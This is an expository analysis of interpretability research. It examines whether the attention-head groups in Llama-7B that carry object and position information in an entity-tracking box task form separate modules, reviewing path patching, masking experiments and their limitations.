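# Whether attention heads for object, label and position form separate modules in entity tracking

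## The task, the tools and what a modular account would require

Entity tracking is the ability to follow which properties or contents belong to which entity in a text. A language model needs it to continue the prompt "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the" with the word "apple". The prompt mentions several objects, and the model has to select the right one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out the algorithms inside trained neural networks, want to know which parts of the model do this and whether each part has a separate function.

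In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for groups of attention heads that carry object, label or position in Llama-7B, an open language model from Meta. Attention heads are small units that copy information from one word to another. Some groups carried the identity of the correct object, and others carried its place in the list. No group mainly carried the label, which is the letter on the box, and one group fitted none of the three descriptions.

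If such groups are modules, one could describe, test and repair them one at a time. How far the evidence supports calling them modules depends a good deal on what "module" means.

### The box task

The task comes from *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023). Its prompts describe seven boxes with up to three objects each, then up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them, and end with "Box N contains". Kim and Schuster wanted a test that models could not pass by using shortcuts. In an earlier experiment with beakers of coloured liquid, a classifier had read the correct state of about three quarters of the beakers from a model's internal activations. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the data and found that most questions were about beakers that still held their initial contents or had ended up empty. On the remaining questions, the classifier was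 right 3.1% of the time.

Prakash and colleagues simplified Kim and Schuster's box task. They kept seven boxes, labelled each with a random letter, and dropped the operations, so the objects never move. They also named the object before the box, writing "The apple is in Box F" instead of Kim and Schuster's "Box F contains the apple". The question therefore never repeats the wording of the list, so the model cannot answer by finding an earlier copy of the question and continuing it. Guessing among the seven objects gives an accuracy of about 14%.

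*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes static prompts, in which the contents of the boxes never change, as tests of binding, the association of an object with its box. It notes that tracking in the real world also requires updating when contents change. Results from static prompts therefore concern only part of entity tracking, namely how a model looks up an association that does not change.

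### How a transformer moves information

Llama-7B is a transformer that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, but later layers can read what earlier layers wrote to it, unless a layer in between has deleted it.

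Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each token separately. Only the heads move information between tokens, so they must bring "apple" from the start of the prompt to the final "the", where the model predicts the next word.

A head has two halves. The first half settles where the head looks. The head computes a query vector from the token at which it is working and a key vector from that token and every earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more attention that token receives. The second half settles what the head copies. The head computes a value vector from each token, averages the values according to the attention, and sends the result through an output matrix back into the residual stream. If x_i stands for the residual stream at token i, then the head adds to it

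W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where A_ij = softmax_j (W_Q x_i · W_K x_j),

leaving out a scaling constant. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, appear only in the attention weights A. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine only the copied content.

In the box prompt, a head at the final "the" might look at "apple" and copy it forward. Its query then has to match "apple" and no other object, and nothing in the word "the" supplies that. An earlier head must have put it there. Suppose the earlier head, also working at the final token, has written something that amounts to "first in the list". The later head computes its query from the same residual stream, so its attention now lands on the first object. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-composition. In V-composition an earlier head changes what a later head copies: one head brings information to the "F" in the question, and a second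 head, looking at that "F" from the final token, copies the information onward. (An earlier head can also change a later head's keys, which is K-composition.)

The difference affects where one can draw module boundaries. Elhage and colleagues observe that two heads joined by V-composition act much like a single unit, since two copying steps in a row amount to one. Changing a later head's query changes where that head attends, which a single copying step cannot do. A boundary where position information is converted into object information is therefore easier to defend than one between two heads that relay the same information.

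Prakash and colleagues searched only among the attention heads and left every MLP layer in place. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had also searched only the heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how GPT-2 small supplies the missing name, Mary, when a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". Yet when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. Grouping the heads can therefore describe how information travels, but it leaves open how the MLPs transform that information on the way.

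### Patching and ablation with two boxes

Researchers usually use activation patching to find out what information an attention head carries. They run the model on a source prompt and save the head's output. Then they run the model on a destination prompt, replace the same head's output with the saved one, and see how this affects the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method step by step.

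Take as the source "The book is in Box M, the cup is in Box T. Box T contains the", and as the destination "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the". Left alone, the model should answer "cup" to the source and "apple" to the destination. Now patch one head at the final token. If the destination answer becomes "cup", a word that occurs nowhere in that prompt, the head carried the object itself. If the answer becomes "computer", the head probably carried something like "second in the list", which later heads then applied to the destination's own list. The box label cannot explain this, because the destination has no Box T. (A test for labels needs a pair of prompts that share their letters.)

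With only two boxes, however, the answer "computer" is weak evidence of a position signal. A patch that only damages the signal for "apple" leaves "computer" as the obvious alternative. With seven boxes, such damage would much less often produce the object that a position signal predicts.

If the answer stays "apple", either the head carries nothing that differs between the two prompts, or other heads make up for the change. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patching corrupted activations into a working run, which tests whether the model needs a component, from patching working activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether that component is enough to restore the answer. Neither result implies the other, since corrupting one head changes nothing if another can do the same job, and restoring one head isn't enough if the answer depends on both.

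Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes the head's contribution without putting a rival answer in its place. In the two-box case, these prompts would have other objects, letters and questions. The average no longer favours "apple" over "computer", but it keeps whatever the head adds every time, such as a signal that the name of an object comes next. Wang and colleagues preferred mean ablation to setting the output to zero, which gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average.

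The choice of prompts for the average matters. A head that only detects that the text is a list of boxes would appear to have no effect if the average were taken over lists of boxes, because its output hardly varies among them. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem. In each of their sentences one name occurs twice, and an average over those sentences would have preserved that fact, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

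### What "modular" has to mean

Complete separation would be too strict a standard, because the parts of any working mechanism affect one another. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962) proposed a weaker standard, which he called near decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, the links between subsystems are weak but not negligible, and in the long run each subsystem depends on the others "in only an aggregate way". Simon's example is a well-insulated building with good walls between its rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. A few hours after a disturbance, the cubicles in a room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. The rooms even out over several days, and one temperature reading per room is enough to predict how one room warms another.

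A transformer does not settle over hours, so Simon's time scales have no obvious counterpart in it, but his idea of the aggregate does carry over. If twenty heads compute that the apple comes first in the list, and later heads use only the result "first", then the twenty form a part with a narrow connection to the rest. If the later heads depend on the details of individual outputs, the grouping is only a convenient description. Simon also cautioned that complex systems without this kind of structure may largely escape our observation and understanding. A method that begins by sorting components into groups favours systems in which groups exist.

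For the box task, the modular claim is that the attention heads the model uses to answer fall into groups, each carrying the object, the label or the position. The groups would interact only through the information they pass on, so one could describe or change one group while the others kept working as before. Such a division is a modular decomposition, and it has to pass five tests.

1. Each group carries one kind of information. Patching an object group should transfer the object, and should not transfer a position or a label.
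2. The members of a group behave alike. What holds for the group should hold for a head picked from it.
3. One can change the groups separately. Damaging or improving a group should alter its own function and spare the functions of the others.
4. The groups together account for the behaviour. The model should still answer correctly without the remaining heads, and no important contributor should stand outside the groups.
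5. The division holds in other models and tasks.

In neuroscience, the standard evidence that two parts can be changed separately is double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) applies this test to artificial networks. It works well when the functions serve different tasks. But if one group of heads finds a position and the next uses it to retrieve an object, damage to either ruins the same answer. Telling them apart then requires examining the signals between them, for example by supplying the correct position from another run and checking whether the model still retrieves the object. A further complication is that Prakash and colleagues count a head at a particular token as one component, so the same head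 can belong to two groups at two tokens. Patching can change the head at one token only, while editing its weights would change it at both.

Passing the first test, which checks whether a component carries information, does not guarantee that the component is separable. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could identify the school subject of a text from a model's activations with more than 85% accuracy, although no subject had a dedicated set of neurons supporting it. Other functions are separable. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the neurons important for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Distinguishing these two cases required removal experiments.

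The behaviour of a group of heads also doesn't show what each head does. A few heads can produce the whole effect of a patch while the others in the group do little or do something else. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in the small model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head. Across 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

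If researchers ablate every head outside a set and the model still answers correctly, this shows that the set as a whole accounts for the behaviour. It does not show that they have divided the set into the right groups, because the result would be the same under any division. Backup heads can also make a group look dispensable when the model normally depends on it. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that took over the copying of names only after they had removed the heads that normally do it. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, one measurement put such compensation at about 70% of the lost effect.

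Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about the prompts used in the experiment. A division that passes the first four tests when the boxes' contents stay the same could still fail once someone moves the apple.

If groups of heads fail as modules, the model's object and position signals could still be perfectly separable in some other description, because heads may be the wrong unit. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds that attention behaviours usually span several heads, and *Beyond Components* (2025) finds several distinct functions inside single heads, along separate directions in their weights. Saha and colleagues give the clearest case, in small recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. In one type of network, removing individual units gave no double dissociation between two unrelated tasks, a score of 0.00 on their index.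 When they looked for combinations of units instead, the score rose to 0.37 with a rotation of the activations and to 0.47 with a more general linear transformation.

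## How the four groups of heads were found

Prakash and colleagues found the groups by working backwards from the model's answer. They first looked for the attention heads that write the answer into the residual stream at the final token, then for the heads that influence those, and so on until they reached the list of boxes. Each group is one stage of this search, so whether a head belongs to Group A, B, C or D depends on where its output goes, regardless of what that output contains.

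The search used 300 prompts from the simplified box task, which names each object before its box. This order prevents copying, and it also limits how a head can find the object. In "The apple is in Box F", the vector at "apple" depends only on the words up to "apple", so it cannot encode that the apple is in Box F. A head looking up the contents of Box F cannot find "apple" by matching the letter, so it must use information already available at that word, such as its place in the list. In Kim and Schuster's order, "Box F contains the apple", the letter would also have been available. The model's reliance on position may therefore be partly due to the word order of the prompts.

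### Path patching

In ordinary activation patching, a change to one head spreads through all the later layers, so a head that alters the answer may have acted directly or through other heads. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues developed for GPT-2 small, measures one connection at a time.

Suppose one wants to know whether a head in layer 12 influences the query of a head in layer 21. The procedure has four runs:

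1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Do the same with a "noise" prompt.
3. Run the original prompt again, giving the layer-12 head its output from the noise run and holding every other head at its original output. Save the query that the layer-21 head would now compute.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with everything working normally except that the layer-21 head uses the saved query.

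Any change in the final answer comes through that one connection. But the MLPs are not frozen in the third run, so the connection includes whatever they do to the signal between the two heads. If an MLP between them converted a box's letter into a position in the list, path patching would attribute that step to the heads at either end.

Prakash and colleagues scored each connection by the relative change in the probability of the correct object:

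score = (p_patch − p_org) / p_org

Here p_org is the probability in the original run and p_patch is the probability after patching. If the model gives "apple" a probability of 0.60 and the patch lowers it to 0.45, the score is (0.45 − 0.60) / 0.60 = −0.25. A patch that raised the probability to 0.63 would score +0.05, which would suggest that the head had been making the correct answer less likely. At each stage, Prakash and colleagues kept the connections with the most negative scores. Because the score is relative, a drop from 0.04 to 0.03 also scores −0.25, so prompts where the model gives the correct object a low probability count as much as prompts where it gives a high one.

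Each noise prompt had random objects and box letters and a random question, so patching from it disturbs the object, the label and usually the position at once. A strongly negative score shows that the answer depends on something that passes along the connection, but not which of the three it is.

### From the answer back to the list

In the prompt "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the", the heads with the strongest direct effect on the output operate at the final "the" and attend mainly to "apple". These heads form Group A, and a prominent member is L21H3 (head 3 in layer 21).

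Path patching into Group A's queries, which help direct its heads to "apple", led to Group B. Group B's heads also work at the final "the", but they attend to the "F" in the question. Their values depend on Group C, whose heads work at that "F" and attend to the earlier "F" in the list. Group C's values depend on Group D, whose heads work at the earlier "F" and attend to the words of the segment containing it, "The apple is in Box F".

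In forward order, the route starts in the segment that Group D reads, passes through the two F's to the end of the prompt, and there directs Group A's attention back to "apple". Prakash and colleagues conclude that the model fetches the object directly from the word "apple" rather than from the "F" in the question. Group A's attention supports this, but Group D's segment also contains "apple", so path patching does not rule out that the object's name travels along the chain as well.

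Wang and colleagues had found a chain with the same structure in GPT-2 small. Some heads copy the missing name to the output, others influence the queries of those heads, and earlier heads supply the values that this second group uses. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeated the search in the larger GPT-2 Medium and found the same arrangement. Some of the resemblance may come from the method, since researchers choose at each stage whether to follow queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues followed the values of the second group because these mattered most, although several other heads had a significant effect through the keys. A chain built this way shows the strongest route and can leave out weaker ones.

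Prakash and colleagues also checked the route with attention knockout, which does not depend on having picked the right heads. They prevented every head at the final token, in all layers, from attending to one chosen earlier token, then lifted the block one layer at a time to see when accuracy recovered. Accuracy depended on attention to the letter in the question in earlier layers and to the correct object in later ones. Blocking a random earlier token did not lower accuracy. Repeating the test at the letter in the question showed that early layers bring in information from the matching letter in the list.

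The two experiments support the links that Groups A, B and C make, though only at the level of whole layers. Only path patching supports the link that Group D makes, because neither experiment blocked the earlier letter from attending to its own segment.

### From 90 entries to 72

Path patching ranks heads but supplies no cut-off. Prakash and colleagues began with 50 heads in Group A, 10 in B, 25 in C and 5 in D, then removed those that contributed little. They could not simply test the heads one by one, because other heads may cover for a missing one. For each head v they therefore chose a set K of other heads from the same group, removed K from the circuit C, and measured how much v still added:

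contribution of v = [F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)] / F(C without K and v)

F is the accuracy on 500 prompts. For most heads, Wang and colleagues had removed the head's whole class. Removing a whole group of 50 heads would lower accuracy so much that no single head could make up for it, so Prakash and colleagues chose K greedily. For every other head in the group, they compared the circuit's accuracy without that head to its accuracy without both that head and v. They ranked the heads by this difference, which measures how much v matters when that head is missing, and put the highest-ranked, up to 30% of them, into K.

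Suppose the accuracy is 0.50 without K and 0.49 without both K and v. The contribution of v is then 0.01 / 0.49, or about 2%. Prakash and colleagues dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, so v stays. With an accuracy near 0.50, that threshold amounts to three answers out of 500, so a different sample of prompts could easily have changed which borderline heads they kept.

| Group | Works at | Attends mainly to | Feeds | Entries before pruning | Entries after | Layers |
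|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | final "the" | the correct object | the output | 50 | 40 | 14–29 |
| B | final "the" | the letter in the question | queries of A | 10 | 7 | 11–19 |
| C | the letter in the question | the same letter in the list | values of B | 25 | 20 | 1–13 |
| D | the same letter in the list | the words of its segment | values of C | 5 | 5 | 8–12 |

Group D starts in layer 8, and eight of the twenty heads in Group C are in layer 8 or below. Those eight cannot receive information from Group D and must get it elsewhere, so the link from D to C can hold for at most twelve heads. Group C is therefore less of a single stage than the chain suggests.

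Prakash and colleagues tested the 72 entries together by mean-ablating all the other heads. The circuit then named the correct object in 66% of the prompts, the same as the full model, which gives a faithfulness of 0.66 / 0.66 = 1.00. There are 55,296 possible entries (1,024 heads times 54 tokens), according to their conference slides, and the circuit keeps about 0.13% of them. It does as well as the full model with this small selection, which is good evidence that the search found a main route to the answer.

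The comparison with random circuits adds less evidence. Ten random selections, with the same number of heads at each token, had an average accuracy of 0.00. Guessing among the seven objects would give 0.14, so with random heads the model evidently no longer picks an object from the list. The comparison shows that most selections of this size break the model, but not that these 72 heads are better than a slightly different 72. Random heads did much better in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), where they scored 0.34 in the newer model Llama-3B, against 0.71 for the chosen circuit.

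A faithfulness of 1.00 also means only that the circuit and the full model have the same total accuracy, 66%, which they could reach on different prompts. Faithfulness can exceed 1.00. Prakash and colleagues found a larger circuit of 175 entries in a fine-tuned version of the model, and it reached an accuracy of 0.77 when they tested it in the original Llama-7B, compared with the full model's 0.66. They suspect that some of the ablated heads normally make the correct answer less likely. The pruning rule kept only heads that improve performance, so the match at 0.66 may partly come from leaving out helpful and harmful heads whose effects roughly cancel. Later removal tests suggested that some heads outside the 72 contribute. The circuit's accuracy of 0.66 also depends on all the MLPs, which were kept along with the 72 entries.

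### Heads that belong to several groups

Each of the 72 entries is a head at a particular token, and some heads appear more than once. In the lists that Prakash and colleagues published, L11H23 is in Groups B, C and D, L12H23 is in B and D, and both L13H0 and L13H14 are in B and C. The 72 entries therefore come from 67 distinct heads. Group B has the most overlap, as four of its seven heads are also in another group.

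A later list by Haklay and colleagues keeps 64 of the entries. It omits L13H0 and L13H14 but still includes L11H23 in three groups and L12H23 in two, so they count 64 heads when there are only 61 distinct ones.

The same weights can have different effects at different tokens because their inputs differ. If L11H23 follows the pattern of its groups, it reads the segment when applied at the earlier "F", the earlier "F" when applied at the question's "F", and the question's "F" when applied at the final "the". All three could be described as the same operation, collecting information from a related earlier word. But the head cannot carry a signal along the whole chain by itself, because all three steps happen in layer 11 and none can read what another has just written.

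Because of this overlap, a module cannot be equated with a set of heads. The overlap does not show that there are no modules, however, because no head belongs to two groups at the same token. While the model processes a prompt, the groups could still exchange information as narrowly as a modular account requires, just as a program can call one subroutine from several places without mixing up its callers.

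The overlap matters much more to anyone who wants to change a group, because editing or retraining the weights of L11H23 would alter Groups B, C and D together. Group B is hardly a separate part if that means it can be changed on its own.

None of the shared heads is in Group A; all the overlaps are among the groups that V-composition connects. The link from B to A, which runs through queries, therefore remains the most promising place for a module boundary. But when Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, five of the original 40 Group A heads turned up in Group B. Both groups work at the final token, so only the destination of a head's output determines which of the two it belongs to.

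## Tests for object, label and position information

Path patching shows which later heads a head influences, but not what information passes between them. To find that out, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking (DCM), a form of activation patching that learns which heads to patch. A desideratum is a set of examples, each with an original prompt, an alternate prompt and a target answer. They chose the prompts so that object, label and position information would lead to different answers. If the patched heads carry the information being tested, replacing their outputs in the original run with those from the alternate run should make the model give the target answer.

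### Why one desideratum is not enough

DCM comes from Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, who used it to find the parts of LLaMA-13B that look up the value of a variable. Suppose the model has to complete "x = 5, y = 2, x + y =", where the answer is 7. Davies and colleagues wrote two desiderata for prompts of this kind:

- *Value dependence:* the alternate prompt has a different x, say 4. Patching the components that look up x should change the answer to 6.
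- *Operation invariance:* the alternate prompt has x − y instead of x + y, with the same values. Patching the same components should leave the answer at 7, because x is still 5.

The search covered all 1,600 attention heads and all 40 MLPs, with patches only at the final token. When trained on value dependence alone, it picked ten components that passed the value-dependence test in 93% of cases. But when the alternate prompt changed the operation, patching these components left the answer unchanged in only 11% of cases. When trained on both value dependence and operation invariance, the search picked ten components that passed the value-dependence test in 84% of cases and the operation-invariance test in 82%.

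Only one MLP appears in both sets. Training on value dependence alone selected only MLPs, nine of them in layer 27 or later, and Davies and colleagues suggest that these write the finished result of the sum. That would explain both scores. If the alternate is 4 + 2, they would bring in 6, which is also the target. They would bring in 3 if the alternate is 5 − 2, although the answer should stay at 7. Training on both desiderata selected mostly heads in layers 11 to 19, where one would expect the model to fetch x before doing the arithmetic. On multiplication, which the training examples did not include, these components scored 84% on value dependence and 91% on operation invariance.

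If Davies and colleagues had stopped at 93%, they would have mistaken components that write the answer for components that look up x. A mask therefore has to be tested on both what it should change and what it should leave unchanged. Prakash and colleagues trained each of their masks on a single desideratum, so the training did not penalise a mask for also transferring other information.

### Learning the mask

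In the box task, every head in a group gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and a mixture replaces its output:

w × (output in the original run) + (1 − w) × (output in the alternate run)

A weight of 1 leaves the head alone, and a weight of 0 patches it completely. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −logit(target) + λ Σ (1 − w), with λ = 0.01.

The logit is the model's raw score for a word, before conversion to a probability. The first term of the loss falls as the target's logit rises. The second term adds 0.01 for every fully patched head, which discourages including heads that don't help. Rounding the mask's weights to 0 or 1 at the end gives a list of selected heads.

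Prakash and colleagues trained three masks for each of the four groups, one per desideratum. They trained on 1,000 examples for two epochs, in batches of 32. They then patched the selected heads on 500 new examples and counted how often the model gave the target, repeating this ten times with fresh samples.

Trying every combination of heads would have been impossible for Group A, since 40 heads have more than a trillion subsets. Testing the heads one at a time was feasible but could have missed heads that work together. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) patched pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and found that the joint effect on a measure of gender bias could differ markedly from the sum of the two separate effects. The smaller groups did not need a learned mask, because Group B's seven heads have only 128 subsets and Group D has only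 32 subsets. Testing every subset in both groups would have shown whether gradient descent had found the best one.

The penalty is also very small, at 0.01 per head. The mask includes a head if patching it raises the target's logit by more than that. A rise of 0.01 improves the target's odds against any other word by about 1%. The penalty for patching all 40 heads of Group A is only 0.4. The mask could therefore include a head that contributes almost nothing, and the number of selected heads is a poor measure of how much each one contributes.

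Rounding also adds some uncertainty to the head counts. On a gender-bias task, Yan and colleagues found that many DCM weights were still far from 0 or 1 when training ended. Rounding a weight of 0.45 to 0 turns a half-patched head into a fully patched one, and many such changes together can lower performance. Davies and colleagues had found that rounding usually made little difference on their own task. The box-task accuracies were measured by patching with the rounded weights, so they already include any loss. The head counts are more sensitive to rounding, because weights just above and just below one half round in opposite directions.

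A different search method can also select different heads. Yan and colleagues used their own method on the arithmetic desiderata in LLaMA-13B, again asking for ten components, and it selected eight heads and two MLPs. Five of the heads were among the nine that Davies and colleagues had found, but neither MLP matched theirs. The five shared heads are probably important, but evidently more than one mask could pass the tests.

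### Which answer each kind of information predicts

Prakash and colleagues illustrate their three desiderata with three boxes instead of seven. In the original prompt, the document is in Box X, the pot is in Box Y and the cross is in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. Without patching, the answer is "document". In every alternate prompt, the book is in Box A, the cup is in Box B and the computer is in Box C. The alternate prompts differ only in which box the question is about.

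| Desideratum | Box in the alternate question | If the heads carry the object | If they carry the label | If they carry the position | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | B | cup | no prediction | pot | cup |
| Label | Y | no prediction | pot | no prediction | pot |
| Position | C | computer | no prediction | cross | cross |

For the object desideratum, the alternate question is about Box B, which holds the cup. As in the earlier two-box example, object information would produce the answer "cup", and position information would select the second object in the original list, the pot. Label information would not select any object, because the original prompt has no Box B.

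The position desideratum works in the same way with Box C. Position information ("third") would give "cross", the third object in the original list, while object information would give "computer". An answer of "cross" is good evidence of position information because it is not the correct answer to either prompt and does not appear in the alternate prompt. The heads cannot have copied the word from there, so the model must have combined the position from the alternate prompt with the list from the original.

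For the label desideratum, the alternate question is about Box Y, which is not in the alternate list, so the question has no correct object or position there. Only the letter Y can lead to an answer, which is "pot" in the original prompt.

The object and position desiderata use the same kind of prompt pair and differ only in the target, so each test partly checks for the other kind of information. If the heads selected for the object also passed on a strong position signal, some of the wrong answers in the object test would be "pot". Counting these answers would have helped measure how separate the two groups of heads are, but the published results include only how often the model gave the target.

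### Object heads and position heads

The object mask selected all 40 heads in Group A. The position mask selected 5 of the 7 heads in Group B and 14 of the 20 in Group C. None of the 5 heads in Group D was assigned any of the three functions. Prakash and colleagues therefore call Group A the value fetcher heads, Group B the position transmitter heads and Group C the position detector heads.

They present the accuracies of the patched heads in a bar chart and don't give the numbers in the text or tables. They describe Group A as mainly sensitive to the object test, Groups B and C as responsible for position, and Group D as insensitive to all three tests. These descriptions show which function was strongest in each group, but not how large the label effect was in any group or how much position information Group A transferred alongside the object.

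The head counts do not establish whether each group carries only one kind of information. Four groups and three desiderata make twelve masks, but the published table gives a count only for the main function of Groups A, B and C. All 40 heads in Group A passed the object test. If the position mask had also selected, for example, 15 of them, Group A would carry more than one kind of information, but the table would look the same.

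Group A's result was fairly predictable. Prakash and colleagues used path patching to select these heads for their direct effect on the answer, and the target in the object test is the answer to the alternate prompt. Any component that writes the final answer would pass, just as the late MLPs passed the value-dependence test in LLaMA-13B. The test does rule out the possibility that Group A only strengthens or weakens candidate answers supplied by other components, because then "cup" could not have appeared as an answer to a prompt without a cup.

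Group B's result is more informative, because path patching did not guarantee it. Group B's heads mainly pass on position, moving the model to the same place in a different list. They could instead have influenced where Group A attends by passing on the object's name or a mixture of signals. The result supports the boundary between the two groups, since Group A receives position information and outputs object information.

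DCM gives no comparable reason to separate Group B from Group C, since both carry position information. A modular account based on these tests alone would have one module for position, with Groups B and C as its two stages, and another for the object.

Some heads in Groups B and C matter to the answer but don't pass the position test. Haklay and colleagues appear to have left these heads out of their later list, since its total of 64 matches the 40, 5 and 14 selected heads plus the five in Group D. If so, the two Group B heads that failed are L13H0 and L13H14. A head that failed may still carry position information, but too little to outweigh the penalty, or its weight may have ended just on the wrong side of the one-half cutoff.

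### What "position" means

An object's position could be the number of words before it, its rank from the start of the list, or its rank from the end. Prakash and colleagues ran eleven further tests to distinguish between these possibilities. They patched the five position heads in Group B, each time from an alternate prompt with one additional change. The original list was the document, the pot, the magnet, the game, the bill, the cross and the map.

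| Change in the alternate prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No commas between the items | 0.38 |
| Extra words between an object and its box | 0.38 |
| An extra comma after each object | 0.36 |
| Unrelated text at the start | 0.35 |
| Unrelated text at the end | 0.34 |
| An extra object and box at the end | 0.31 |
| An extra object and box at the start | 0.25 |
| Three extra boxes mentioned before the correct item | 0.20 |
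| The object "is not in" the box | 0.18 |
| The box named before the object | 0.16 |
| "Incorrect box segment" | 0.16 |

Adding unrelated text makes little difference. An introductory remark moves every object several words later, but the accuracy is still 0.35, close to the 0.38 for removing the commas. Text at the end changes the distance between the objects and the question, and the accuracy is 0.34. Group B's signal therefore seems closer to a place in a sequence of objects than to a word count, whether from the start or back from the question.

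Adding an object and its box at the start of the alternate prompt helps to show whether position is counted from the start or the end of the list. In the published example, this prompt lists eight objects, and the question is about the fifth, which is fourth from last. In the original list, the fifth object is the bill and the fourth from last is the game. The target was "game", which matches the count from the end, and accuracy fell to 0.25. When the extra object was at the end, the target followed the count from the start. The question was about the seventh of eight objects, and the target was "map", the seventh in the original list. Accuracy was 0.31.

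The model therefore gave the target more often when the target agreed with a count from the start, and Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model numbers the associations from there. The difference of 0.06 is probably more than noise. They report a variance of 0.02 for both tests, but this is about what the standard deviation would be for samples of 500. Still, if the model only counted from the start, it should rarely have answered "game" in the first of these tests, and 0.25 is well above the chance level of 0.14. The signal may be imprecise, so that the model easily confuses neighbouring places, or it may include some information about the distance from the end. Reporting how often the model answered "bill" would have helped to settle this.

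Mentioning three extra boxes before the correct item lowered accuracy to 0.20, even though those boxes were empty. This suggests that boxes as well as objects contribute to the count. Two other tests changed the relation between the object and the box. Accuracy was 0.18 when the alternate prompt was worded to put the object "not in" the box, and 0.16 when the box was named first. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the meaning of the association matters too.

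Both of these low scores have simpler explanations. If the prompt says only that the wheel is not in Box G, the question about Box G has no correct answer, so the model may have had no position to pass on. Naming the box first restores the copying shortcut that Prakash and colleagues reordered their prompts to prevent. If the model took that shortcut, the heads in Group B may not have received the usual position signal. The scores are therefore consistent with the signal being purely ordinal but absent under the changed prompts.

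The "incorrect box segment" test is hard to interpret. In its published example, the target is one place later than the position of the queried object. The mismatch may be a deliberate control, in which case a score near chance would be the desired result. But the example for the extra comma test has the same mismatch, and that test scored 0.36, similar to the other tests with small changes in wording. At least one of the examples probably contains a misprint.

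Even the highest score, 0.38, is modest. Suppose the model first works out a position and then uses it to find the object, getting both steps right in 66% of ordinary prompts. Patching takes the first step from the alternate run and the second from the original run. If the five heads carried the entire position signal, the patched model should also reach roughly 66%, at least when the only change is a missing comma. The shortfall suggests that, although Group B is an important channel for position, other heads at the final token still hold the original position and compete with the patched ones.

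### Why the label result is weak

No group of heads mainly carried the label. The model must still use the letter to find the right box, because nothing else in the question identifies the box. The label test could have missed the letter's effect for several reasons.

One reason is that the question in the alternate prompt is about Box Y, but the list has only Boxes A, B and C. Heads in Group C normally attend from the letter in the question to the same letter in the list, and here there is no match. A head that passes on the label only after finding a match would have no label to pass on. The patch might also bring in whatever the model does when a question has no answer, which could disturb the original run. The problem is worse for Group D, because its heads work at the earlier mention of the queried letter, and the alternate prompt in the example has no such token.

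The word order creates another difficulty. Even if a head at the final token did carry the letter Y, no later head could match it directly to "pot". As *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also notes, a direct lookup by label is not possible when the answer comes before the label in its item. Groups A and B could have carried the label without any effect on the answer, and the test would have recorded nothing. (Later evidence from internal vectors indicates that labels do guide retrieval when the order allows it.)

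A further reason is that the model may not need any head to carry the label. The letter in the question is itself a token, so its identity is in the residual stream from the start. Group C's heads can use it in their queries, match it against the letters in the list, and copy back a position. DCM replaces only the outputs of heads, so it would classify Group C as carrying position even if comparing letters were essential to what the group does. If so, Group C performs the label function and there is no separate group for it.

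A better alternate prompt would use the same letters as the original in a different order. For example, it could put the book in Box Z, the cup in Box X and the computer in Box Y, and ask about Box Y. Each kind of information would then give a different answer when patched into the original prompt. Object information would give "computer", label information "pot" and position information "cross", while "document" would mean no change. The alternate question would also be an ordinary one that the model can solve. This would fix the missing match but not the problem of word order. Fixing word order would require prompts that name the box first and a question worded differently enough to prevent copying.

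### Masks inside fixed groups

Davies and colleagues searched every head and MLP in the model for components that met their desiderata. Prakash and colleagues searched only within the groups that path patching had already identified. Each mask could remove heads from a group but could not add heads from outside it or move heads between groups. The finding that 14 of the 20 heads in Group C carry position therefore does not show that the heads carrying position are concentrated there, and it cannot confirm the boundaries of the groups.

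Searching over all the heads would be a stronger test. If a position mask trained on every head at the final token selected mostly Group B, two different methods would agree on the group. If it selected heads throughout the model, Group B would look more like the part of a wider position system with the largest measured effect on Group A. A wider search would also improve the label test, because heads outside the four groups could carry the label.

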